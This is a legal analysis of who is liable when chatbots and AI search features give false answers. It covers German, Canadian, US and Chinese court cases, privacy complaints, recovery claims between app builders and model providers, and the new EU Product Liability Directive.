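The judges reasoned that people considering a cosmetic procedure care a great deal about a doctor's qualifications, and that the clinic must have known this because it had advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. The clinic denied this advertising in its first reply to the claim and admitted it only eight days before the judgment. The judges added that the law is especially strict about health because mistakes can have serious consequences. They concluded that a careful company would have expected visitors to ask whether its two best-known doctors were specialists,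 and would have considered that the chatbot might invent an answer.

The clinic was as responsible for its contractor Curia Consulting's failure to anticipate the problem as it would have been for its own. Under the unfair competition law, a business is liable for breaches committed within it by employees and by others working on its behalf. The rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by delegating work. The furniture shop would be in the same position with its software firm.

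After the warning letter, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and had a keyword filter added to remove the word from finished replies. The judges took these changes as evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot and that it could easily have prevented the error from the start.

The second conclusion deserves some caution, because being able to block an error easily once someone has pointed it out doesn't prove that a company could have predicted it among thousands of possible ones. Härting's lawyers similarly call it virtually impossible to foresee every reply. The judges answered that this question was obvious, which is convincing for a doctor's qualifications but would be less so for an unusual question about, say, parking. The passage on foreseeability therefore suggests a modest standard, in which a company lists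 the questions that customers are likely to ask and that matter to their decision, and tests those first.

The repair also had a drawback that the judges didn't discuss. A filter that removes the word *Facharzt* from every reply would prevent the chatbot from telling patients when a doctor really is a specialist. And it wouldn't stop the chatbot from calling the directors "fully trained plastic surgeons", which would mislead visitors in much the same way.

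### Warnings and leading questions

Lastly, the clinic argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The judges rejected this, as Rivers had rejected the similar argument about Air Canada's web page. They added that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they regard machines as less prone to error than people, but cited no evidence for this. They argued more persuasively that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot to communicate with its customers if it had really expected them to distrust it.

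Neither decision mentions an on-screen warning, such as the one Anthropic's terms require. A specific warning next to the answer might help a company more than the general public's knowledge of AI. But the company would still have to overcome Rivers's objection, because it would be asking customers to check one part of its website against another.

The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. They didn't need to decide this because the three questions about the doctors were neutral. A Munich court considered a related problem in a copyright case. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), responsibility for an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not if the user's request was simple. That case was under appeal and concerned a different area of law.

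Courts will probably have to draw this line soon, because real customers often ask leading questions. The woman with the sofa might have written, "You give everyone 60 days, don't you?" and honestly believed it, perhaps because she had read the old page. Her case is very different from that of someone who spends an hour trying to trick the chatbot into offering a free sofa. If courts treated both as provocation, companies could escape responsibility for models that simply agree with the customer.

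### What the order requires, and whether it will stand

The order forbids the company to describe its directors by any of the three titles it used in the chat. The fine can reach 250,000 euros for each breach, and if the company can't pay, its managing directors could be detained instead. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two doctors as liable, but the defendant was their company. The company must also pay the 260 euros, interest and the costs of the case.

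The association didn't have to prove that the clinic had been careless or that any patient had relied on the answers. The clinic was still liable after repairing the chatbot, because under German law a single breach creates a presumption that the company will repeat it, and normally only a promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption. The clinic may have been reluctant to sign such a promise because it would have owed money if the chatbot ever repeated the claim.

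Carelessness does matter for a fine, because the clinic can be fined only for a breach of the order that is its own fault. If the filter failed in an unforeseeable way despite thorough testing, the clinic could argue that it shouldn't be fined. Its test records would help support that argument, though they couldn't have prevented the order.

The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new legal questions. The law firm CMS's case tracker, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final in June. A losing party normally has one month from receiving the full written judgment to appeal, so the clinic has probably decided by now, but whether it appealed is unclear from public sources. The association can enforce the ban before the judgment becomes final if it deposits 10,000 euros as security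 for each of the three titles.

### Two rulings with different uses

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Aesthetify |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The customer | A consumer association |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Misleading commercial acts |
| Did the claimant have to prove carelessness? | Yes | No, though a later fine requires fault |
| Did the claimant have to prove a loss? | Yes | No |
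| What the company had to do | Pay 812.02 Canadian dollars | Stop making three claims, and pay 260 euros, interest and costs |
| What the decision reveals about the chatbot | Almost nothing | An AI system that, according to the clinic, used its own correct texts |
| Authority | Doesn't bind other courts | A higher regional court, but not final as of June 2026 |

DLA Piper concludes that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful. That fairly describes the order against the clinic, but it goes too far for Moffatt's case. Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care, and the airline made no real attempt to show it had met that standard.

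The difference would also matter to a German patient seeking compensation. Since 2022, the unfair competition law has allowed consumers to claim damages, but only if the company was at least negligent. To show negligence, the patient could cite the Hamm judges' view that the false answers were foreseeable and easy to prevent. She would still have to prove her loss, such as the cost of a treatment she wouldn't have booked if she had known the doctor wasn't a specialist.

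If the furniture shop were in Germany, a consumer association could probably obtain an order against it over the false 60-day claim without finding a customer who had hired a van. The shop could not defend itself by blaming its software firm. The case would be easier than the one against the clinic because the false claim was on an old page of the shop's own website before the chatbot repeated it.

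Lawyers elsewhere expect similar results. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) says Swiss courts would probably decide a case like the clinic's the same way. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still took Moffatt's case as its starting point, more than two and a half years after the ruling. In June DLA Piper knew of no comparable American decision, but a California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Two weeks after the Hamm judgment, a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, according to the headnotes of LG München I (2026), but Google supplies both the model and the product.

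### The companies that weren't in court

Neither ruling decides how much of the loss a model provider should bear. Moffatt sued only the airline, and the decision doesn't mention any supplier. In the German case, Curia Consulting was not a defendant, and the judgment doesn't name the company whose model wrote the three answers.

Other companies may also be at fault, even though the court held the clinic responsible to the public for its contractor's work. The judges didn't ask whether the contractor had broken its agreement with the clinic, whether the model was unusually likely to invent qualifications, or whether the model's provider had warned anyone about that, because the association could win without evidence about the contracts or the model.

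## When is the maker of a model liable for what it says?

In almost every ruling on this question so far, the company that trained the model also ran the product that gave the false answer. Claimants have sued Google over its search page, OpenAI over ChatGPT, and the Chinese company Baidu over its search app. The courts therefore judged these companies largely for what they had shown to users. A provider that rents a model to the furniture shop's software firm, however, doesn't run the chatbot. None of these courts had to decide whether such a provider is liable, so the rulings matter to it only if their reasoning also fits its case.

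### Google's answer about a publisher

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. Together, this overview and another six days later contained accusations that the shop lured customers into hidden subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that had never happened, and changed its name to avoid recognition. Both ended with advice for victims.

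The model had confused the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary asked a Munich regional court, LG München I, for an interim injunction, a fast order to stop doing something. The court granted most of the request on 28 May (case number 26 O 869/26).

Like the beauty clinic, Google asked for the milder treatment that German law gives a company that only helps others break the law. An ordinary search engine gets this treatment, so it has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation.

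The judges refused because they considered the overview Google's own statement. Its wording and arrangement differed from those of all the linked pages. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of them, such as that the publisher was connected with the dubious companies. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms. The publisher didn't have to prove that Google had been careless.

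Google relied on a 2018 Federal Court of Justice decision that spared search engines a general duty to check. That court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't easily check pages whose authors it doesn't know. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because links already make the internet usable without a summary, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used without contacting any author. That comparison amounts to a groundedness check, which the overviews should have failed.

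They also thought the law would have a gap if Google were not liable. The publisher couldn't sue the law firm, because the firm's article was about somebody else. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious fabrication might have nobody to sue.

But a groundedness check would have missed some of the claims the judges prohibited. Some, such as the claim that the publisher ignored letters and kept demanding money from people who had paid, may have come from angry customers' online reviews. The judges held that Google had adopted these claims by rewriting them, and that it had to show they were true because they were so damaging. Reviews by unknown users were not enough proof. An operator can therefore lose even when its sources support the answer, if those sources are unreliable.

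The overview had also said that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The judges thought this did little harm to the publisher's reputation, so for this claim the publisher had to show that it was false, and it hadn't.

Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources.

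The publisher's lawyers had complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but didn't have to decide this because Google had received one. They saw no reason to limit the duty to obvious violations after that. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks this point may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview is.

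Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats one of the prohibited claims. The order awards no damages. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. That didn't help Google, because it hadn't signed a binding promise and couldn't rule out that its system would generate the old claims again.

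### Does the Berlin ruling contradict it?

Four days later, a Berlin court rejected an application about the same kind of summary (LG Berlin II 2026, 52 O 62/26 eV). The published copy hides the search company's name, but the judges refer to an earlier EU ruling on Google's adverts as one about this defendant. When users asked for "scent twins" of a perfume group's brands, the AI listed makers of cheaper imitations and linked to their websites. The group claimed that this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition.

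The outcome didn't depend on whether the lists were true. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark itself, meaning it controls the use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The judges found that neither condition was met. In their view, users understand that the AI only summarises other websites. The competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine aren't competitors. The perfume group had also made clear that it wasn't accusing the search company of ignoring a complaint.

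The two results are therefore compatible, but the courts' descriptions of AI search are harder to reconcile. The Munich judges thought that readers take an overview as a finished answer and that Google alone influences how its AI works. The Berlin judges thought that users don't expect the search company to create its own content, and that the company has no decisive influence over what the summary contains. In their view, the content depends entirely on which published information the AI identifies as relevant to the query.

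This difference is partly legal, because controlling the use of a trademark isn't the same as being responsible for a statement. The facts also differed. The perfume lists apparently reported what other websites offered, while the Munich overviews contained accusations that no website had made. The Berlin description doesn't fit a hallucination well, because a court that applied it to a false accusation would have to explain which third party the accusation came from.

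Lawyers disagree about which view will prevail. Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability, citing earlier decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and the beauty clinic case from Hamm. But he doesn't discuss the Berlin ruling, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability for AI Overviews only in principle.

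The published Munich and Berlin judgments don't show whether the losing side appealed. The deadline has passed in both cases, so any appeal must already have been filed. It could go only as far as a higher regional court, because German law doesn't allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim proceedings. The Federal Court of Justice could still decide the question in full proceedings between the same parties, or give guidance if the beauty clinic case reaches it.

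### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. As Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case.

Riehl was better placed than an ordinary reader to check what ChatGPT told him. He edited a website about guns, sat on the foundation's board and had access to the real complaint. When he pasted passages from the complaint into the chat, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he sent a link instead, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, then produced the invented summary. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

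Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

1. **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms and the screen warned of errors, and Riehl knew enough about the lawsuit to be suspicious.
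2. **No fault.** Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence of its work to reduce and warn about errors. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the danger. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough.
3. **No recoverable damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He couldn't claim punitive damages either, because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

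The first and third grounds depend heavily on how Riehl responded to the summary. Both would have been much weaker if he had believed and published it and Walters had lost sponsors as a result. The second ground could help OpenAI in many more cases, because few people outside a model provider can show which training method or filter would have prevented a particular false sentence. But the decision came from one trial judge and doesn't bind courts in other states.

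### Two Chinese cases with different results

In 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese company's chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and insisted on it when he objected. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he sued for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in full. It hasn't published the judgment, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, describes it using the court's summary. The court found that the promise of 100,000 yuan didn't bind the company, because a chatbot can't make legal commitments and the company hadn't used it to express an intention to pay. It also found that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise. The Canadian tribunal in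 the Air Canada case decided differently on reliance, but that chatbot had described a discount the airline really offered.

For the false information itself, the court applied ordinary fault liability. It treated the chatbot as a service and not a product, because its output has no standard, stable quality that an inspector could test. It then set out three duties for a company that provides such a service:

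- **Harmful content.** The company must strictly review harmful and illegal content, but it doesn't have to guarantee that every ordinary answer is correct.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that AI wrote the answer and that the answer may be wrong. For specialist questions that affect someone's safety or property, it must give a clear warning at the right moment.
- **Accuracy.** It must use the industry's usual methods and reach at least the average level of reliability on the market. The requirements are higher for healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship.

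The company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and had submitted evidence of its technical safeguards. Liang hadn't suffered actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The accuracy duty gives judges something to measure, but it could be a low standard. If all the leading chatbots invent facts about small universities, a company whose chatbot does the same is no worse than average. It is also unclear whether judges should compare models by their accuracy or by how often they guess.

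Cai's October 2026 article also discusses a second Chinese case, very probably *Li Xiaoliang v. Baidu*, which Chinese commentators regularly compare with the Hangzhou case. According to the Legal Daily (法治日报) article *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Li is a lawyer in Nanjing who searched for himself on Baidu in September 2024. The AI answer showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe next to the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. A People's Court Daily report adds that the invented crime was that he had caused an explosion.

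Li complained repeatedly, but Baidu didn't fully remove the claim, so he sued for about 450,000 yuan and a public apology. Baidu replied that it couldn't foresee hallucinations and that the law shouldn't punish a neutral technology provider for the technology's limits. The judges disagreed and held that Baidu had a higher duty to review the content and prevent harm, because it had combined a text and a photograph into new content and published it, whereas an ordinary search engine collects information.

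Li won only a written apology. Baidu had deleted the text by the time of the trial, Li had no proof of his losses, and the judges took into account that the technology was at an early stage. An appeal court in Nanjing upheld the decision in 2026. Baidu lost on the same basic principle of fault that had protected the Hangzhou company. Wrongly reporting a criminal conviction is a much more serious and foreseeable error than getting a detail about a campus wrong, and Baidu had received complaints.

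In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that fits both results. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it makes fault the normal basis for liability when AI causes harm, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how far each party could foresee and control the risk, and what each did to prevent harm. The guidance isn't legislation, but courts are likely to follow it. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), a People's Court Daily (人民法院报) account of the drafting, mentions both hallucination cases as examples of the problem.

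The guidance also makes a service provider liable for the resulting harm if a model's output damages someone's reputation or privacy and the provider doesn't act promptly after receiving notice, as 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains. This rule would help someone in Li's position, but not Liang, whose reputation the chatbot hadn't damaged.

### Why warnings worked in Georgia but not in Munich

A warning can stop the reader from believing a false statement, and it can show that the company took care. The Georgia court gave weight to both effects, but neither helped Google in the Munich case.

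| Case | Who could read the false answer | What warning they had | What the claimant had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | One journalist who knew the subject | In the chat, on the screen and in the terms | A believable false statement, fault, and damages | OpenAI won |
| Munich | Anyone who made the search | None in the overview itself | A false, damaging statement by Google | Google must stop |
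| Hangzhou | The user who sued | On the welcome page, in the agreement and in the chat | Fault and harm | The company won |
| Nanjing | Anyone who searched for Li | Not reported | Fault, plus proof of loss for damages | Baidu must apologise |

The facts explain much of the difference. ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't open the document, then claimed to summarise it in the same conversation. Riehl was the only reader of the summary, and he didn't believe it. An AI Overview reaches anyone who types the same words, including people who only glance at the first line. The Munich judges found no warning in the text itself, and readers had to open a small menu beside it to see a further explanation.

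The law matters at least as much. Walters wanted money, so he had to prove fault and a basis for damages, and evidence of warnings helped OpenAI show that it had been careful. The Munich publisher wanted the statements to stop, and German law requires neither fault nor proof of loss for that.

If Google had printed "AI can make mistakes" above the answer, a German court might have found that fewer readers trusted it blindly. The warning probably wouldn't have protected Google, though, because the judges' main point was that a speaker remains liable even if readers can check the claim. OpenAI's warnings might not have protected it in Georgia if thousands of people without the journalist's background knowledge had read the accusation against Walters on a search page.

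Warnings are weakest as a defence when the claim comes from the person the answer is about. Liang had seen the warnings before he relied on the chatbot, but Li never had a chance to accept or reject the risk that strangers would read a false claim that he had been convicted. A warning protects someone like Li only if it makes those strangers doubt what they read.

### Wolf River and the privacy complaints

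A lawsuit against Google could test how far the reasoning in *Walters* goes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this and is claiming at least $110 million.

If Wolf River can prove the cancellations, it will have two things Walters lacked: readers who believed the claims and a financial loss. If the court doesn't consider it a public figure, it may also avoid the actual malice rule, and negligence could be enough. The two sides first argued over whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and by late 2025 no judge had ruled on whether Google was liable. Cai's survey still used *Walters* as its only American example in October 2026, which suggests there had been no major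 ruling by then.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August, so no court decided whether Meta was liable.

People in the EU can also complain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data. The Munich publisher couldn't use it because the law doesn't protect companies.

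The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two such complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. Birthdays follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get such facts wrong.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second, far more serious complaint, this time with the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. ChatGPT's answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made the story more believable to anyone who knew him. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but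 noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

Neither complaint had led to a published decision by late 2025. The clearest official view so far is in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT by a task force of European data protection authorities. The task force welcomed warnings about errors but said they were not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. If the authorities apply that view in a formal decision, a disclaimer will be even less useful under the GDPR than it was in Munich. It is still unclear what a provider would have to do instead, because nobody can simply look up a false sentence in a trained model and delete it.

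### A provider that only supplies the model

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a rival's owner was convicted of fraud, and the rival sues the model provider. Under the Munich reasoning, the first candidate for liability would be the shop, because it introduced the chatbot and showed the answer to its customers, as the beauty clinic from Hamm did. The provider influences the model, but not the instructions, the documents or the screen.

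The provider might still be liable for contributing to the violation. The Munich judges explained that German law can also hold a company responsible for another's violation if the company knowingly contributed to it and had the legal power to prevent it. A provider that has never heard of the rival could hardly have prevented the false claim. Its position would be much worse if the rival had already complained that the model was making the same accusation in several builders' products, because only the provider can correct such an error at its source.

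A court applying Georgia's fault test would look at how the provider had trained and tested its model, and that evidence would be much the same for a model rented to a builder as for ChatGPT. But a supplier normally gives its warnings to the builder, so the provider would have to argue that it could reasonably expect the builder to pass them on to readers.

Chinese legal experts cited by 法治日报 want separate duties for the model provider, the company that puts the system into use, and the suppliers of its tools, depending on how well each can foresee and control the risk. The Supreme People's Court's guidance also distinguishes between developers, service providers and users. Its section on intellectual property allows courts to excuse a company that gives away open-source code and openly describes the code's functions and risks. It is unclear whether judges would treat a false statement from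 a downloaded model the same way.

Someone who uses a model can be liable even if its maker is not. In another Hangzhou case, described by the newspaper Workers' Daily, a blogger published an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated company as an important subsidiary of a well-known one. The well-known company sued, and the court ordered the blogger to publish a correction and pay 30,000 yuan, because the blogger knew the text came from AI and might be false but had neither checked it nor clearly labelled it.

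### Should liability depend on fault?

The best argument for strict liability is that victims can rarely prove carelessness. The company holds the test results, training records and logs, and Walters lost partly because he couldn't show what OpenAI should have done differently. A company that earns money from millions of answers can also spread the cost of the few that do serious harm, while a lawyer whom the model falsely describes as a convicted criminal bears the whole loss. If companies only have to match the market average, they also gain little legal protection from doing better.

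The best argument against such liability is that companies would stop giving many useful answers. Suppose a search company earns 20,000 euros from a million answers about whether businesses are honest, or 2 cents per answer. If one answer in a thousand contains a false accusation and each costs 5,000 euros in damages, the company owes 5 million euros. Its revenue would cover only four such mistakes in a million answers, and no current model is reliably that accurate, so the company would probably refuse to answer these questions. Users would then lose the true warnings about dishonest businesses too. Grünecker similarly fears that treating every output as the provider's own statement would encourage companies to block too much.

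The Munich judges would probably reply that users still have the links. That is a good answer for a search page but a weaker one for a chatbot that someone uses to understand a long contract or a medical report.

Chinese courts and scholars add that text is less dangerous than a physical product. In 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang defends different rules for self-driving cars and generative AI, arguing that a language model outputs information and doesn't injure anyone directly. This is reasonable when a model gets a campus wrong, but less convincing when a medicines app tells a man to combine ibuprofen with his blood thinner. The lawyers who described the Hangzhou case also leave open what a company would owe if a hallucination caused someone's death.

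German law avoids some of these problems by separating the remedies. A company must stop repeating a falsehood even if it was careful, but normally has to pay damages only if it was at fault. The victim can get the false claim removed without investigating how the company trained its model, and the company doesn't risk ruinous damages for a mistake it couldn't have prevented. But someone who has already lost customers must still prove fault to recover their losses.

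Strict liability would be hardest to justify for a provider that only supplies a model, because the provider would have to pay even when the shop's chatbot accurately repeated the old returns page. A narrower rule could make the provider strictly liable only for claims the model made that were not in the documents it received. To apply that rule, a court would probably need the software firm's logs to see which passages the model had received.

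## Can the builder recover its loss from the model provider?

A builder that has compensated a misled customer will usually recover little or nothing from the model provider if the customer lost only money. The provider doesn't promise accuracy in its contract, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses. The builder has a better chance if the false answer injured someone, because the injured person might also have had a claim against the provider, and the two companies may then have to share the compensation. The builder still needs records showing that the model caused the error.

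Two invented cases show the difference. In the sofa case, the furniture shop has deleted its old returns page. The search finds the right passages, but the model tells an ordinary customer that she has 60 days to return her sofa, which is the period for club members. She asks on day 20 and waits until day 40, so the shop refunds the 900 euros she paid. In the methotrexate case, a clinic offers its patients an app that a small company built on a rented model. A woman with arthritis asks how often to take methotrexate. The leaflet in the app's document store says once a week, but the reply says once a day. She follows the reply and ends up in hospital. Her losses, including treatment, lost wages and pain, come to 100,000 euros.

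The model misread a correct document in both cases, which gives the builder about the best starting position it could hope for.

### The contract claim over the sofa

The shop has no contract with the model provider, so it would first try to recover the 900 euros from its software firm. Whether it succeeds depends on what the firm promised. The law in many countries also requires contractors to work with reasonable care, and the firm would struggle to show that it did if it never tested the chatbot on such a common question.

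The firm can then turn to the provider, but it would have to prove that the provider made a promise and broke it, that the breach led to the false answer, and that the firm suffered a loss the contract allows it to claim. Proving a promise is the main obstacle, and the firm's best hope is OpenAI's warranty that its services will work broadly as documented. If the documentation described a function that copies exact sentences from a supplied document, and the function returned sentences that weren't there, the firm could call that a breach. A general description of the model as good at answering questions from documents would help much less, because the model could misread one passage and still fit that description.

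The provider would also point out that the firm had agreed to evaluate the outputs itself. If the firm still won, it could recover only 200 of the 900 euros, because the contract caps recovery at one year's fees. If the firm instead served 50 such shops and one faulty model update cost each of them 900 euros, it would lose 45,000 euros. It could then recover up to 10,000 euros, which might justify a dispute.

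A dispute between the builder and the model provider would normally go to private arbitration. The Air Canada and Aesthetify decisions don't show whether either company later claimed anything from a supplier.

### Contribution between wrongdoers

A company that has paid for a harm can sometimes claim a share from others who are liable for the same harm. This claim, called *contribution*, doesn't require a contractual promise. In England, a 1978 statute lets courts divide the loss according to what is just, given each party's responsibility. German law starts from equal shares, but courts adjust them to reflect how much each party contributed to the harm.

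The shop can share the loss with the provider only if the provider is also liable to the customer, and the sofa claim probably fails on that requirement. The customer lost money but suffered no injury or damage to her property, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Under English law, such a claim generally depends on whether the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant for the statement, which is hard to argue when she has never heard of the provider. The shop's position is even weaker if it wasn't legally liable and refunded her out of goodwill.

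Negligence law protects people against physical injury much more readily than against purely financial loss. In the methotrexate case, suppose a court finds the builder 60% responsible, the provider 30% and the clinic 10%. The builder is assigned 60% because it skipped the review by a qualified person that the provider's usage policy required. The patient can usually collect the full 100,000 euros from the builder, which can then claim 30,000 from the provider and 10,000 from the clinic.

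The provider may reply that its liability cap applies to this claim too. If the cap does apply, and the builder's fees are as low as those in the sofa case, the builder would bear almost all of the provider's share. Whether the cap applies depends on its wording and on national law. The builder could be even worse off if it has agreed to indemnify the provider.

### Component suppliers in American law

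American courts have a special rule for companies that supply parts. A company that makes a sound valve generally isn't liable when another company builds it into an unsafe pump, because the valve maker didn't design the pump and can't study every possible use of its valves. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows a claim against the supplier in two situations:

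- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Ordinary technical advice about the component doesn't count as substantial participation.

If the app's search had found only a leaflet for a different drug, the provider could fairly call its model a sound part in a faulty product. But the model had the right leaflet, so the builder would argue that the model itself was defective. A single error wouldn't be enough to prove this, because every model sometimes misreads a text. The builder would also need evidence, perhaps that the provider could reasonably have used a safer design, or that it knew of this fault and didn't warn about it.

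A provider could defend itself against the builder's claim by pointing to its warnings. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by warning the company that buys the material, if it reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. Anthropic's terms, which oblige builders to tell users to check factual statements, could support this defence. The defence would be weaker if the provider knew that builders were ignoring the clause, because relying on them would then be less reasonable.

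A federal judge in Florida applied the component rule to a language model in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had had long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let the claim against Google proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. A provider that only rents out a model and has never spoken to the builder is in a much safer legal position than the provider described in the complaint.

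None of this helps with the sofa, because American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

### The new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December.

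Software now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company is a manufacturer if it develops the product, has it developed, or puts its own name on it. So if the clinic's app launches in January 2027 under the clinic's name, both the builder and the clinic could be manufacturers.

The model is probably a *component*, which the Directive defines as any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. This includes an online service if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A rented model seems to fit, although the Directive doesn't name general-purpose models.

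A builder that uses an open-weight model may have nobody to share the loss with. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and if a company builds such software into its product, that company alone is liable for the software's defects. It is unclear whether a large company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services is acting commercially.

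Products already on the market stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the new rules take effect may bring an older product under them. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also makes the product more hazardous. Replacing the model in an existing medicines app with one that guesses doses more often could meet that test.

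### Lost money and false information

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. In the recitals, which explain the law's aims, the European Union adds that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability. The 900-euro refund and the van hire therefore fall outside the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

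The same chatbot could still cause damage that the Directive covers. If it told a customer to clean her leather sofa with bleach, she could claim for the damage. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that she would no longer have to bear the first 500 euros herself. The Directive also covers financial losses that follow from an injury, so the methotrexate patient can claim her lost wages.

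She faces a different difficulty. One recital states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product" and gives media files and e-books as examples of content outside the rules. The builder and the provider could argue that a chatbot's reply is also just information.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object.

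American judges reached much the same result in 1991, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to give the result it was designed for.

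The patient would argue that the product is the app, not the sentence it displayed. The recitals list AI systems among the kinds of software that the Directive covers. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The "information" exclusion appears only in a recital, which can help courts interpret the Directive's articles but can't override them.

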